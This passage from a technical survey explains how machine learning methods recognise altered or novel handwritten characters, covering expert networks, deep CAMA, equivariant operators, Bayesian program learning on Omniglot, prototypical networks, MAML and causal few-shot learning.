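The experts specialise because only the winner is updated. Suppose three experts receive an inverted 3 and their outputs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the second learns from this image, so it becomes slightly better at restoring contrast and more likely to win the next inverted digit. This update does not help it undo shifts, so other experts can still win the shifted digits.

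In 7 of 10 runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one alteration. In the other three, one expert learned to undo two alterations and another learned to undo none. The researchers then passed altered test digits through the highest-scoring expert and on to an ordinary MNIST classifier, without retraining it. The classifier's accuracy rose from 40% on the altered digits to nearly the 99% it reached on unaltered ones. Most of the improvement came within about 600 steps.

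Further experiments tested which parts of the procedure mattered:

- With only 64 normal images instead of 30,000, the experts still specialised, and the classifier reached 96%.
- With six experts for ten alterations, accuracy never exceeded 72%. With 16, the surplus experts won almost no images and could be removed.
- Without identity initialisation, only one run in ten gave reasonably good results, because one expert could win many kinds of image early on and the others never caught up.
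- A single network with about twice as many parameters as all ten experts together learned to undo contrast inversion and little else.

Parascandolo and colleagues gave altered Omniglot letters to experts trained only on digits. In the examples they print, each expert changes letters in the same way as digits. They also show three experts restoring letters that had undergone noise, inversion and a shift in succession. The researchers chose these three experts themselves because they knew which alterations they had applied. The only evidence for Omniglot is these example images, and the paper reports no classification accuracy for the restored letters.

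The architecture probably made this transfer easier. Each expert has five layers of 3 by 3 filters, so every output pixel depends on a patch of at most 11 by 11 pixels. This patch is too small to cover a whole digit, so an expert has little opportunity to learn a separate rule for each digit. For the same reason, an expert could not undo a large rotation, which moves some pixels far outside the patch.

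### When the discriminator cannot tell the experts apart

The competition depends on the discriminator's scores. In *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, Mashhadi and Nowaczyk (2023) found that these scores become unreliable when the alterations are small. If a digit has moved only two pixels, the outputs of several experts may look equally normal, so the wrong expert may win and learn from the image.

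To isolate the problem, they replaced the discriminator with a program that was given the alteration applied to each image. The experts then learned to undo shifts of one pixel and of five pixels about equally well, and a classifier correctly identified about 97% of the restored digits. The difficulty therefore lay in assigning images to experts.

They fix this by forcing the experts' internal outputs to differ. After the fourth layer, the program subtracts from each expert's output the part that points in the same direction as an earlier expert's output. For example, if the first output is (1, 0) and the second is (1, 1), the second becomes (0, 1). When one expert seems to be handling several alterations, the program also moves its lowest-scoring images to an expert that has won none.

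With these changes, the experts needed about 3.5 times fewer steps to separate the alterations, though each step took about 10% longer. With two-pixel shifts, the new method separated the alterations, while the original failed even after many more steps. However, the experts are no longer independent, because changing one affects those after it. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk leave open whether their experts also work in new situations, such as on unfamiliar characters.

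### Separate variables for style and alteration

Zhang and colleagues model how the altered image arises instead of restoring it first. Their deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA, is a neural version of the diagram in which the character Y, the style Z and the alteration M cause the image X. One network generates an image from a label, 64 numbers for style and 32 for alteration. A second network estimates the alteration from the image, q(m | x), and a third estimates the style from the image, label and alteration, q(z | x, y, m).

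During training on normal digits, M is fixed at zero. Training then maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of each image and its label, which is the average over styles z, drawn from q, of

log [ p(x | y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ]

The bound is high when the model can generate the image from a plausible style. If the training data also includes altered images, the model estimates M for them and needs no description of the alteration.

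To classify an image, the program first estimates M. For each possible label, it then samples styles to estimate the joint probability of the image and that label. Bayes' rule converts these into label probabilities. If the joint log-probability is −100 for the label 7 and −102 for the label 1, and all other labels are far less likely, the image is a 7 with probability 0.88.

The effect of an unfamiliar alteration is not known in advance, so Zhang and colleagues continue training the model on unlabelled altered images. The training objective sums each image's probability over all the labels, so the model has to give the image a high probability under at least one of them. They update only the networks that process M and keep those that process the character and the style fixed, as one would expect if the alteration is the only mechanism that differs.

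The main experiments shifted MNIST digits vertically or horizontally. When trained on normal digits alone, deep CAMA was only slightly more accurate on vertical shifts than an ordinary network. After further training on unlabelled shifted digits, it was clearly more accurate. As little as 1% of the shifted data was enough, which would be about 100 images from the MNIST test set. Further training on shifts in one direction did not reduce accuracy on shifts in the other.

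Training an ordinary network on shifts in one direction reduced its accuracy on shifts in the other, and a larger network did no better. In a convolutional network, adding vertical shifts to the training data reduced accuracy on horizontal ones, but adding horizontal shifts had little effect on accuracy on vertical ones. Deep CAMA stayed accurate on vertical shifts when its training data included horizontal ones. Its variables also had the intended meaning, since setting M to zero and regenerating a shifted digit moved the digit back to the centre.

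The extra training usually used half of the altered test images, without their labels. The gain therefore applies only when a user can collect a batch of altered characters before classifying them. The model also has to generate realistic images, which is much harder for photographs than for digits. On a test with only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, deep CAMA classified 88.9% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary convolutional network.

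### Going beyond the range seen in training

All these methods need training examples altered about as strongly as the characters to be recognised later. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, by Dinh and Deny, tests whether a network trained on small rotations and shifts can learn to undo large ones.

An encoder turns the image into a list of 70 numbers. An operator φ, a matrix, changes this list to match one step of the alteration to the image. For rotations in steps of 36 degrees, the list can consist of seven blocks of ten numbers, and φ moves every number one place along within its block. Ten moves return each number to its starting place, just as ten steps return the image to upright. A network that has learned to match one move to a 36-degree rotation can undo a half-turn by moving the numbers back five places, even if it has never seen an upside-down digit.

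In training, the network receives two versions of the same digit, altered by k₁ and k₂ steps. It encodes both and applies φ backwards k₁ times to the first and k₂ times to the second. The loss penalises any difference between the two results, along with errors in classifying the first. φ is either fixed in advance or learned by the network. When it is learned, an added penalty pushes φ applied N times towards no change.

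The number of steps is unknown at test time, so the program tries every possible number and compares each result with 2,000 stored examples that it has already brought back to the canonical position. It keeps the number that gives the closest match.

Dinh and Deny used MNIST digits on random chequered backgrounds, without the 9s because a rotated 6 looks like one. The training images had rotations of up to 72 degrees or shifts of up to four pixels. The test images included rotations of every angle and shifts of up to 14 pixels, and ink shifted past one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in percent.

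| Alteration | Ordinary network, inside training range | Ordinary network, outside | Fixed operator, outside | Learned operator, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 74–79 | 25–32 | 86–87 | 86–87 |
| Vertical shift | 78–83 | 14–51 | 94 | 91–93 |
| Horizontal shift | 88–89 | 28–80 | 90–94 | 72–93 |

The learned operator was weakest for the largest horizontal shifts, where accuracy fell to 72%. For rotation, most of the remaining errors came from the search for the angle. When the researchers supplied the true angle, both operators reached about 96% accuracy. With 2,000 stored examples, the search found the right angle for 72% of the images and the classifier labelled 87% correctly, so a wrong angle often still led to the right label. With 100 stored examples, these figures fell to 54% and 76%.

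After training on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, the network also stayed accurate on most digits shifted along both axes. With 14 positions along each axis, there are 196 combinations, but the network needs examples of at most 28 single shifts.

Dinh and Deny name several difficulties. No theory predicts how far beyond the training range an operator remains reliable, and accuracy falls somewhat when alterations exceed that range. It is unclear which layer of a larger network should contain the operator, or what mathematical form it should take for more complicated alterations. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can handle unfamiliar alterations in large, realistic datasets. Training also requires the number of steps for each altered image, which a user with crooked scans would not have. Since every digit in the test also appeared in training, the experiment does not show whether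 the operator works for a new letter.

### Searching for the most typical version

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and transforms each image before classifying it. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries many rotations, scalings and shears of the image, scores each version by how unlike the training data it is, and passes the one with the lowest score to the classifier.

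They compared around 20 scores and nine search methods on data that included MNIST and EMNIST, a similar dataset with letters. Random search followed by small refinements worked best when combined with a score based on distance to stored training examples. On photographs of rotated objects, this approach raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet from 48.0% to 60.7% without retraining.

A low score means only that an image looks typical, so the search can turn a 6 into a 9, much as free alignment turned 8s into 1s in the congealing experiments. The search can also damage characters that were already upright. Lindner and colleagues therefore have the program search only if the original score is above a threshold, and accept the new version only if the score has fallen.

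Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, use large pretrained models to score how typical an image is of those on the web. Their method, FoCAL, also covers changes of colour, lighting and viewpoint. They list three conditions for it to improve accuracy: at least one version of the image must be familiar, the score must favour familiar versions, and the classifier must work best on them. Web images may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar script, because the pretrained models may not reliably distinguish its upright characters from rotated ones.

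The search can also be unstable when two versions of an image are almost equally good. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* points out that such searches are not guaranteed to be continuous. A change of a few pixels can make the program switch from one orientation to another, which may change the label.

### Choosing an approach

Data augmentation and built-in equivariance require no search or restoration. Built-in equivariance comes from the network's design. For example, pooling makes a convolutional network insensitive to shifts. The table compares both approaches with the methods above.

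| Approach | What one must know in advance | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | A program for the alteration, and its range | Retraining the classifier | Wrong labels for other alterations or a wider range, with no warning |
| Learned inversion | Altered and normal examples; for latent operators, also the size of each alteration | Training extra networks and running them on each image | A badly restored image, or a clean image of the wrong character |
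| Adaptation at test time | For a search, the family of alterations; for deep CAMA, which causes the alteration leaves unchanged | Many trials per image, or further training on a batch | Damage to normal images, or sudden changes of label |
| Built-in equivariance | The exact mathematical form of the alteration | Designing a new network and training it from scratch | Confusion between classes that the alteration turns into each other, and no protection against other alterations |

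When a known scanner setting has inverted the digits, one line of code can restore the contrast before classification or invert copies of the training images, so the more elaborate methods are unnecessary. Augmentation is also a sensible first choice for small rotations, provided the user applies it to every class.

Learned inversion makes more sense when the user has many altered images and does not know how they were altered. Its experts can be used with any classifier built for normal characters, including one that gains new classes later. Restored images are also easy to inspect, but an 8 squeezed into a 1 looks like a normal 1, so the user should also check how large a transformation the program applied.

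Searching at test time suits a classifier that the user cannot retrain, as long as most images are normal and the program leaves those unchanged. Deep CAMA needs a batch of images with the same unfamiliar alteration and a model that can generate the characters well. Built-in equivariance is most attractive when the alteration can be described exactly and never changes the label, as with shifts. Rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, so the user has to limit its range or learn a range for each image, as Singhal, Esteves and colleagues do.

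## Recognising novel characters by modelling how they are drawn

A novel character first needs a description in the same terms as the old characters, and undoing alterations does not provide one. Lake and colleagues' Bayesian program learning (BPL) describes each character by a short program that draws it. BPL learns what such programs usually look like from Omniglot's background alphabets, then searches for the programs that best explain a single drawing of a new character.

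### A character as a drawing program

For a character type ψ, a token (one drawing) θ and its image I, the joint probability in BPL is

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ)

The first factor is the prior probability of each type. The second describes how much drawings of one type differ, and the third turns a pen path into pixels. The type ψ replaces the description s in the earlier formula for novel characters, so a new letter only adds a new value of ψ.

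The model generates a type in four steps:

1. Choose the number of strokes. A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts.
2. Divide each stroke into sub-strokes, which are simple movements separated by brief pauses. Each comes from a library of 1,250 primitives, and the choice depends on the primitive before it.
3. Give each sub-stroke a size and five control points, which define a smooth curve.
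4. Choose where each stroke starts. It can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke (5% of cases), at the end of one (11%), somewhere along one (50%), or at a position of its own (34%).

To produce a token, the model follows these instructions with small random changes to the control points, the sizes and the points where strokes attach. It also rescales and shifts the whole drawing, then lays ink along the path and adds blur and pixel noise. The kind of attachment never changes, so a bar that starts along the stem in one drawing does so in all of them.

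Lake and colleagues made the library by grouping about 55,000 sub-strokes from the pen recordings. To estimate how much people's drawings vary, they fitted programs to images of background characters and then refitted the same programs to other drawings of those characters.

### From one drawing to a label

Tef is a new, imaginary letter. It has a stem that ends in a hook to the right, and a short bar that starts halfway down the stem and points right. The user supplies one image of it and no pen recording.

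The program first thins the ink to lines one pixel wide. For tef, these lines have three loose ends and one fork, where the bar meets the stem. An imaginary pen then traces all the lines, and the program repeats this up to 150 times to collect different ways of drawing the letter. At a fork, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(−λ × turning angle), so the pen is most likely to go straight on. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as 90. If λ is 0.05, a pen coming down the stem of tef goes straight on with probability 0.89 and lifts with probability 0.09. The probabilities of turning into the bar and of going back are 0.01 each.

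Next, the algorithm divides the strokes into primitives and scores each resulting program with the model's probabilities. It keeps the five best and adjusts their curves, stroke order and attachments to fit the original image. The best program for tef might draw the stem and hook in one stroke, then a bar that starts along the stem. Another might draw the bar from right to left. If these two had log-scores of −600 and −603 and the rest scored far lower, their weights would be 0.95 and 0.05.

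To compare a new image with tef, the classifier keeps the strokes and attachments of each program and adjusts only the continuous quantities, such as the control points. If w_k is the weight of program ψ_k, the score is roughly

log P(new image | example) ≈ log Σ w_k max P(new image | θ) P(θ | ψ_k)

where the maximum is over possible drawings θ. The score is high if a program can reproduce the new image without bending its strokes more than people normally do.

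Suppose another letter, pel, is the same as tef except that its bar starts a tenth of the way down. The new image has a bar 45% of the way down. If attachment points typically vary by 10% of the stem's length (one standard deviation), the bar is half a standard deviation from its place in tef and 3.5 from its place in pel. Under a normal distribution, the image is then about 400 times more probable as a tef than as a pel, if everything else fits equally well. Comparing pixels doesn't account for which differences are normal. One standard measure of the distance between two images had an error rate of 38.8% on the Omniglot task.

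The classifier also works in the opposite direction. It finds programs for the new image, refits them to the example, and multiplies the first probability by

P(example | new image) / P(example)

If the calculations were exact, this factor alone would rank the candidates in the same order. But the search is approximate, and using both directions worked better in pilot tests.

BPL can change a whole drawing only in size and position, so a strongly tilted or inverted tef would need an additional step, such as one of the methods for undoing alterations.

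### The five Omniglot tasks

Lake and colleagues want a single model to perform five tasks at a human level, only one of which is classification. In the other four, human judges see drawings by people and by the model and guess which are the model's. If the judges are right 50% of the time, they cannot tell the difference.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result for BPL |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Find a new character among 20 from the same alphabet | 3.3% errors |
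| Parsing | Split a new character into strokes and draw them in order | Judges right 59% of the time |
| New examples | Draw more examples of a character after seeing one | Judges right 52% of the time |
| New characters for an alphabet | Invent a character that fits a few given ones | Judges right 49% of the time |
| New characters without constraints | Invent any plausible character | Judges right 51% of the time |

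People made 18 mistakes in 400 trials of the classification task (4.5%), compared with 13 for BPL. This difference is too small to show that the model is better. The 40 participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so Lake and colleagues treat the human error rate as an upper limit.

For the two tasks of inventing characters, the researchers added a component that favours reusing strokes. The model's characters for new alphabets were plausible, but the judges' 49% score does not establish that the model had captured each alphabet's style, because judges did no better when the researchers paired the characters with the wrong alphabets.

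### Which shared knowledge matters

To find out which parts of BPL matter, Lake and colleagues disabled them separately. One version had no learned preference for particular shapes, sizes, positions or attachments. In another, they tripled the assumed variation between drawings of the same character. A third had to draw each character as one continuous curve.

| Version | Classification errors | Judges right about new examples |
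|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.3% | 52% |
| No learned preferences for parts and layout | 3.5% | 54% |
| Too much expected variation | 11.0% | 80% |
| One curve instead of separate strokes | 14.0% | 65% |

Removing the preferences for parts and layout caused about one extra mistake in 400. Classification therefore depends very little on information about which shapes are common in old alphabets. It depends much more on representing characters as separate strokes and modelling how much those strokes vary from one drawing to the next. The preferences do help with inventing characters. When they were removed, judges identified the machine's additions to an alphabet 69% of the time.

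The researchers replaced the learned values for expected variation with ones they knew to be too large, so the increase from 3.3% to 11.0% measures only the harm from bad values. A sensible guess might have done nearly as well as the learned values.

Results from an earlier version of BPL support the importance of variation within strokes. *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, reports an error rate of 4.8% for the model. The rate was 18.2% when the model could explain the difference between two drawings only by changing the size, position or blur of the whole image. The paper relates this restricted version to congealing, the alignment method of Miller and colleagues, but congealing also allows rotation and shear. The comparison therefore does not show how well a full set of whole-image transformations would have done.

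Stroke order and direction are also part of the drawing process. When Lake and colleagues randomised them in the parsing task, judges identified the machine 71% of the time instead of 59%, which shows that order matters for drawing like a person. None of the versions in the table isolates the effect of order on classification.

BPL also needs few previously learned characters. With only five background alphabets instead of 30, its error rate was 4.3% or 4.0%, depending on which five were used. The same reduction raised a convolutional network's error rate from 13.5% to more than 22%.

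### The objection that the designers supplied the mechanism

Lake and colleagues built the knowledge that people write with pens into BPL, and they call its causal representations "prewired". They specified strokes, pauses, attachments and ink, and the model learned the details from recordings of pen movements. *Learning feed-forward one-shot learners* (2016) points out that these recordings give BPL information that image classifiers do not receive, and that its search takes a lot of computation for every new image.

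They answer that an adult who sees a new letter also starts with a good deal of knowledge about drawing. BPL's built-in structure lets it learn from five alphabets. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) gives a practical reason for such restrictions: there are infinitely many possible programs, and focusing on one class of concepts makes the search more manageable.

Despite this objection, BPL is good evidence that a classifier with a suitable model of drawing can reuse it for new characters, though not that a classifier trained on images of old characters will learn such a model by itself. Later work tests the second claim by building in less of the drawing model.

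Rezende and colleagues trained their network on images alone. It builds a new version of the example character on an internal canvas in up to 80 steps. At each step it can write into a small window, which it can move, resize and rotate. It drew convincing variations of characters from familiar alphabets (the weak test), and many of its drawings were still reasonable when the alphabets were unfamiliar (the strong test). When trained on 30 or 40 alphabets, it assigned much lower probability to test images than to training images, a sign of overfitting, but the gap was small with 45 alphabets.

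Even this network relies on a built-in assumption that parts of an image can appear at different positions, sizes and angles. Without the movable window, its average negative log-probability (lower is better) on new Omniglot images was 351.5, compared with 144.5 for a network with the window and the same type of canvas. On training images the difference was much smaller, 170.0 against 141.6, so the window mainly helped the network generalise.

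Rezende and colleagues did not have people judge the drawings. Lake and colleagues doubt that the drawings would pass for human ones, because some vary too much and the strokes are often poorly formed. They also based their criticism on looking at samples, not on a count of judges' decisions.

Feinman and Lake (2021), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, keep more of BPL. Their model still represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes and draws them with a fixed program. Neural networks determine where each stroke starts, what path it follows and whether another stroke comes next, using the strokes already on the canvas as input. The designers no longer supply the four kinds of attachment, so the networks must learn from the recordings that bars tend to touch stems.

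This model misclassified 23 of 400 trials (5.7%). Feinman and Lake attribute BPL's lower error rate largely to its strict rules for how strokes attach, and some of their model's drawings have strokes that do not quite meet. However, their model's networks can learn that some strokes go together, while BPL treats strokes as largely independent, so characters drawn from its basic prior look simpler than real ones. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020), their earlier paper, compared three architectures. The one with the strongest compositional structure generalised best, so replacing more of the structure with a network was not an improvement.

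Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models*, train a model to explain each image as a series of strokes, using only images and no pen recordings. A network proposes the strokes directly, which avoids BPL's slow search. They report that the model matches the best earlier results on one-shot classification. This approach addresses the objection about recordings most directly, although its designers still specified that images consist of strokes.

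| Model | What the designers built in | What it learned, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | Strokes, sub-strokes, kinds of attachment, form of the variation, ink | Primitives, frequencies and amounts of variation, from images and pen recordings |
| Feinman and Lake | Strokes, the split between types and tokens, ink | Where strokes start, their paths and when to stop, from pen recordings |
| Liang and colleagues | Strokes and how to draw them | How to find strokes in an image, from images |
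| Rezende and colleagues | A canvas and a movable window | Everything else, from images |

Recent models use larger networks to learn the regularities of writing. *Stroke Modeling Enables Vectorized Character Generation with Large Vectorized Glyph Model* (2025) fine-tunes a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the next stroke of a character. The model still needs data that list the strokes in writing order. *PenGPT* (2026), a network for handwriting and sketches, takes one to three words by an unfamiliar writer and writes other words in the same handwriting. It therefore learns a new style for known characters rather than new characters.

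Programs have also been useful for more abstract visual concepts. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) combines programs with natural language to solve Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two sets of pictures. The combination exceeds average human accuracy.

### One example and no old characters

*Learning from One and Only One Shot* (Yu, Mineyev and colleagues, 2022) treats each image as a painting on a rubber sheet. The method looks for a mild distortion of one sheet that makes its picture match another as closely as possible, and the remaining difference in ink is the distance between the two images. It gives a new image the label of the nearest example, and it uses neither strokes nor background alphabets.

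To measure distortion, the program places a grid on the sheet and compares, on a logarithmic scale, how much neighbouring grid lines have lengthened. The largest difference is the distortion. For example, if the sheet becomes twice as wide, vertical lines keep their length and diagonal ones grow by a factor of 1.58, so the distortion is ln 1.58 = 0.46. If the sheet doubles in both directions, all lines grow by the same factor and the distortion is zero.

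The search starts with blurred images and moves only the four corners of the sheet, so it adjusts just ten numbers, including two for contrast. It then sharpens the images and adds more movable points. If it started with the fine grid, it would have to adjust 1,570 numbers for an MNIST image and would often get stuck on a poor match.

The method reached 80% accuracy on MNIST with one example per digit and 90% with four. On handwritten letters, a harder task with 26 classes, it needed eleven or twelve examples per letter to reach 75%. On Omniglot's original one-shot task, its error rate was 6.75% (27 errors in 400 trials).

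This result limits what one can conclude from BPL's classification score. With no old characters to transfer from, the accuracy comes from the single example and an assumption about how images of the same thing differ. That assumption alone removes most of the 380 errors that guessing would produce. The result also fits the experiments with disabled versions of BPL, where expected variation mattered much more than familiar parts. Knowledge of drawing still seems to help, since BPL made about half as many errors. BPL can also split a character into strokes and invent new characters.

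The rubber-sheet distance does not count rotation as distortion, so a 6 turned upside down could in principle match a 9 perfectly. Starting from the unrotated image probably prevents most such matches, but the distance does not rule them out. Yu and colleagues note that the method relies entirely on the nearest example, which makes it sensitive to ambiguous or mislabelled ones. They also note that its lead over other methods shrinks as the number of examples grows. The method works only on simple greyscale images such as characters and doodles.

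### What people draw after seeing one shape

If BPL resembles human learning, people should be able to produce new members of a category after seeing one. Choosing the right picture from a set is a poor test of this, because people could compare the pictures instead. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) covers drawing as another way to measure generalisation from one example.

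In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann and colleagues (2022) showed 17 people eight unfamiliar shapes, one at a time. For each shape, each person drew 12 new objects from the same category without copying the original, making 1,632 drawings. Another group copied the original shapes as accurately as possible. When 15 other people saw a copy next to one of the new drawings, they picked the copy as the closer match to the original 95% of the time, so most participants had drawn something new.

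Another 15 people then sorted 320 of the drawings into the eight categories. They were right 86% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and even for the drawings least similar to the originals they were right 79% of the time. They therefore largely agreed with the people who made the drawings on which features a category member must keep.

Some of these features were general. Straight-edged shapes led to straight-edged drawings, and curved shapes led to curved ones. Others were particular parts, such as a spike or a twirl. To test how much such parts matter, the researchers replaced the most distinctive part of each drawing with that of a shape from another category. Sorting accuracy fell to 32%, but only to 69% when they exchanged the least distinctive parts instead.

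Tiedemann and colleagues conclude that people infer a generative model from a single shape. The drawings show that people can generate new members of a category that others recognise. The drawings are weaker evidence that people use the same ability to recognise things, because a person who only checks for a spike or a twirl would also be misled when the researchers swap those parts.

The experiment also does not show that pen strokes are the relevant parts. The participants saw finished outlines made of a body with attached pieces, and they often changed the pieces while keeping their order around the body. This resembles BPL's use of parts and relations, but it could come from general knowledge about objects. The researchers designed the shapes by hand and gave some conspicuous features, which may have made agreement easier than for natural objects or letters.

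Lake and colleagues note that BPL does not yet explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional elements, such as the bar through a 7, all of which people notice in characters. After one drawing of a plain 7, a person who has seen other characters with optional bars might expect a barred version, but BPL has no basis for predicting one.

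## Recognising novel characters by comparison and adaptation

Most few-shot classifiers do not model how characters are drawn. Some compare a new image with the labelled examples, using features learned from old characters. Others start from a network that needs only slight adjustment to fit the examples, and still others take the examples as part of their input.

### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train a network f that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For Omniglot, the list has 64 numbers. The prototype c_k of class k is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image x belongs to class k depends on its squared distance from each prototype:

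p(y = k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖f(x) − c_j‖²)

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and the user supplies two drawings of each of three new letters. The next image has the embedding (3, 3).

| Letter | Embedded examples | Prototype | Squared distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tef | (1, 2) and (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.952 |
| pel | (5, 1) and (5, 3) | (5, 2) | 5 | 0.047 |
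| rin | (2, 5) and (2, 7) | (2, 6) | 10 | 0.0003 |

The classifier answers "tef". To learn a fourth letter, it only has to store a fourth prototype.

Training simulates this situation with old characters. In each round, called an episode, the program picks some classes at random, computes a prototype for each from a few drawings, and classifies other drawings of the same classes. It then adjusts f to lower the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example, this loss is 0.05 if the image is a tef and 3.05 if it is a pel, in which case training moves its embedding closer to the prototype for pel. Snell and colleagues trained with 60 classes per episode, although the test tasks had only 5 or 20, because they found that harder episodes gave better results.

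Such a network can learn a distance that common variation barely affects. For example, two people's drawings of a letter often differ in slant. If slant alone puts their embeddings 3 units apart, it adds 9 to the squared distance, enough to cause a mistake. Training on many characters might shrink this effect to 0.3 units, which adds only 0.09. The same distance works for a new letter if people slant it in the same way and slant does not distinguish it from similar letters. It would fail for a script in which an upright and a slanted stroke were different letters.

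Snell and colleagues show that their rule is also a generative classifier for embeddings. It treats each class as a spherical normal distribution centred on its prototype, with the same spread for every class. BPL also assumes that new characters vary about as much as old ones, but it models variation in pen strokes, so it can draw characters as well as classify them, while a prototypical network cannot turn a prototype back into an image.

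### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, use the old characters to find a good starting point for further training. Their method, MAML, works with any network that learns by gradient descent. Let θ be the initial parameters and L_i the loss on task i. The program first takes a gradient step on the task's labelled examples:

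θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

It then measures the loss of the adapted parameters θ_i′ on other examples of the same task, and changes the starting point to reduce the total over several tasks:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L_i(θ_i′)

Here α and β are step sizes, and the second gradient is with respect to the original θ. MAML therefore optimises for parameters that work well after a step, even if they work badly before it.

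A network with one parameter shows how MAML differs from ordinary training on both tasks together. Task A has the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss 9(θ − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. Ordinary training would settle at 9. With a step size of α = 0.1, one gradient step from 9 leads to 8.1 for task A and 9.9 for task B, with a total loss of 32.85. The best starting point for MAML is 1, from which one step leads to 0.9 for task A and 9.1 for task B, with a total loss of 4.05. MAML can start far from task B's minimum because task B's loss is steep, so a single step covers most of the distance.

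An experiment with sine curves suggests that a network's starting point can store quite specific structure. Finn and colleagues trained a network on curves with different heights and phases, then gave it 5 to 20 points from a new curve. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the adapted network reproduced the other half. A network pretrained on the same curves in the ordinary way could not adapt properly to so few points. The starting point evidently contained the general shape, so the examples supplied only the height and phase.

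That is close to reusing a shared mechanism, but the paper has no comparable test for characters. Finn and colleagues report only accuracy on them, using Omniglot. It was 95.8% on 20-way one-shot tasks, almost the same as the 96.0% for prototypical networks. They note that if the features suit many tasks, adaptation may mostly change the last layer. MAML would then also rely on shared features and a simple rule for each task, as the shared-feature bounds describe.

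### Why high scores and high error rates coexist

Both papers used the easier version of the Omniglot task, with candidates from different alphabets, so an accuracy of 96% leaves more room for improvement than it seems to. Finn and colleagues also chose their 1,200 training characters at random from the whole dataset, so most test characters came from alphabets that were also used in training. Both papers counted rotated characters as new classes, which gave them 4,800 classes for training.

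For their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues retrained prototypical networks on the original single-alphabet task. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much performance depends on the setup.

| Candidates | Background classes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different alphabets | 4,800, with rotations | 4.0% |
| One alphabet | 3,856, with rotations | 6.0% |
| One alphabet | 964 | 13.7% |
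| One alphabet | About 146, from five alphabets | 30.1% |

Without rotated classes, the error rate on the original task more than doubled. Part of this increase may be due to smaller training episodes, which the researchers had to use because few alphabets have 60 characters. With only five background alphabets, the error rate doubled again, while BPL's rose only slightly.

The table's top row also has more background classes, so the table does not isolate the effect of mixing alphabets. A method that learns nothing from other characters gives a cleaner comparison. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, describe the ink of each image with ten overlapping normal distributions, draw extra points from them, and measure how well two characters overlap. On 20-way tasks, the method was right 84.2% of the time with mixed alphabets and 71.0%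 with a single one, so its error rate almost doubled only because the candidates looked more alike.

Counting rotated characters as new classes also trains the network to treat upright and sideways versions of the same letter as different characters, which is the opposite of what a user needs if characters may be rotated.

Later networks have caught up with BPL on the original task when trained on all 30 background alphabets. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018), which the progress report's table omits, reports an accuracy of 98.92%. AttentiveMatcher, the network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, divides each image into 256 local features and learns to match them between two images. It reached 97.5% without rotated classes, or 10 errors in 400 trials compared with 13 for BPL. The paper also reports 100%, but that result used the information that the 20 queries in a task all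 showed different characters, so the program could match them one to one.

With five alphabets, AttentiveMatcher's error rate rose to 21%. Adding rotated classes reduced it to 4.9%, close to BPL's. Lake and colleagues object to adding classes this way because they want to compare machines with people, most of whom have learned only one or a few alphabets. A user who only wants an accurate classifier has no reason to avoid rotated classes, as long as the characters to be recognised are upright.

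AttentiveMatcher did worse when it received pen positions instead of images. Its error rate was then 14.5% with 30 alphabets and 55.3% with five. The paper suggests that convolution helped the image version by making it less sensitive to shifts. A record of the drawing process therefore does not guarantee good transfer if the network has no suitable way to use it.

### Pretraining as a confounder

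None of these methods makes an explicit causal assumption. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make one in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, where they argue that a network's earlier training can mislead it. Suppose the labelled photographs of dogs mostly show yellow grass and those of lions mostly show green grass. A pretrained network represents grass and colour well, so a new classifier may use them as clues and label a lion on yellow grass a dog.

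Their causal graph has four variables:

- D is the knowledge from pretraining.
- X is the list of features that the network extracts from an image.
- C is a description of those features in terms of what the network already knows, such as their similarity to old classes.
- Y is the predicted label.

D affects X and C, X affects C, and both X and C affect Y. In this graph D is a confounder, a common cause that can make X and Y vary together even where X does not affect Y. Yue and colleagues want the effect of an intervention on X, written do(X = x). A standard formula called the backdoor adjustment gives this effect by averaging over the values d of the confounder:

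P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_d P(Y | X = x, D = d, C = g(x, d)) P(D = d)

The function g computes C from the features and the piece of prior knowledge.

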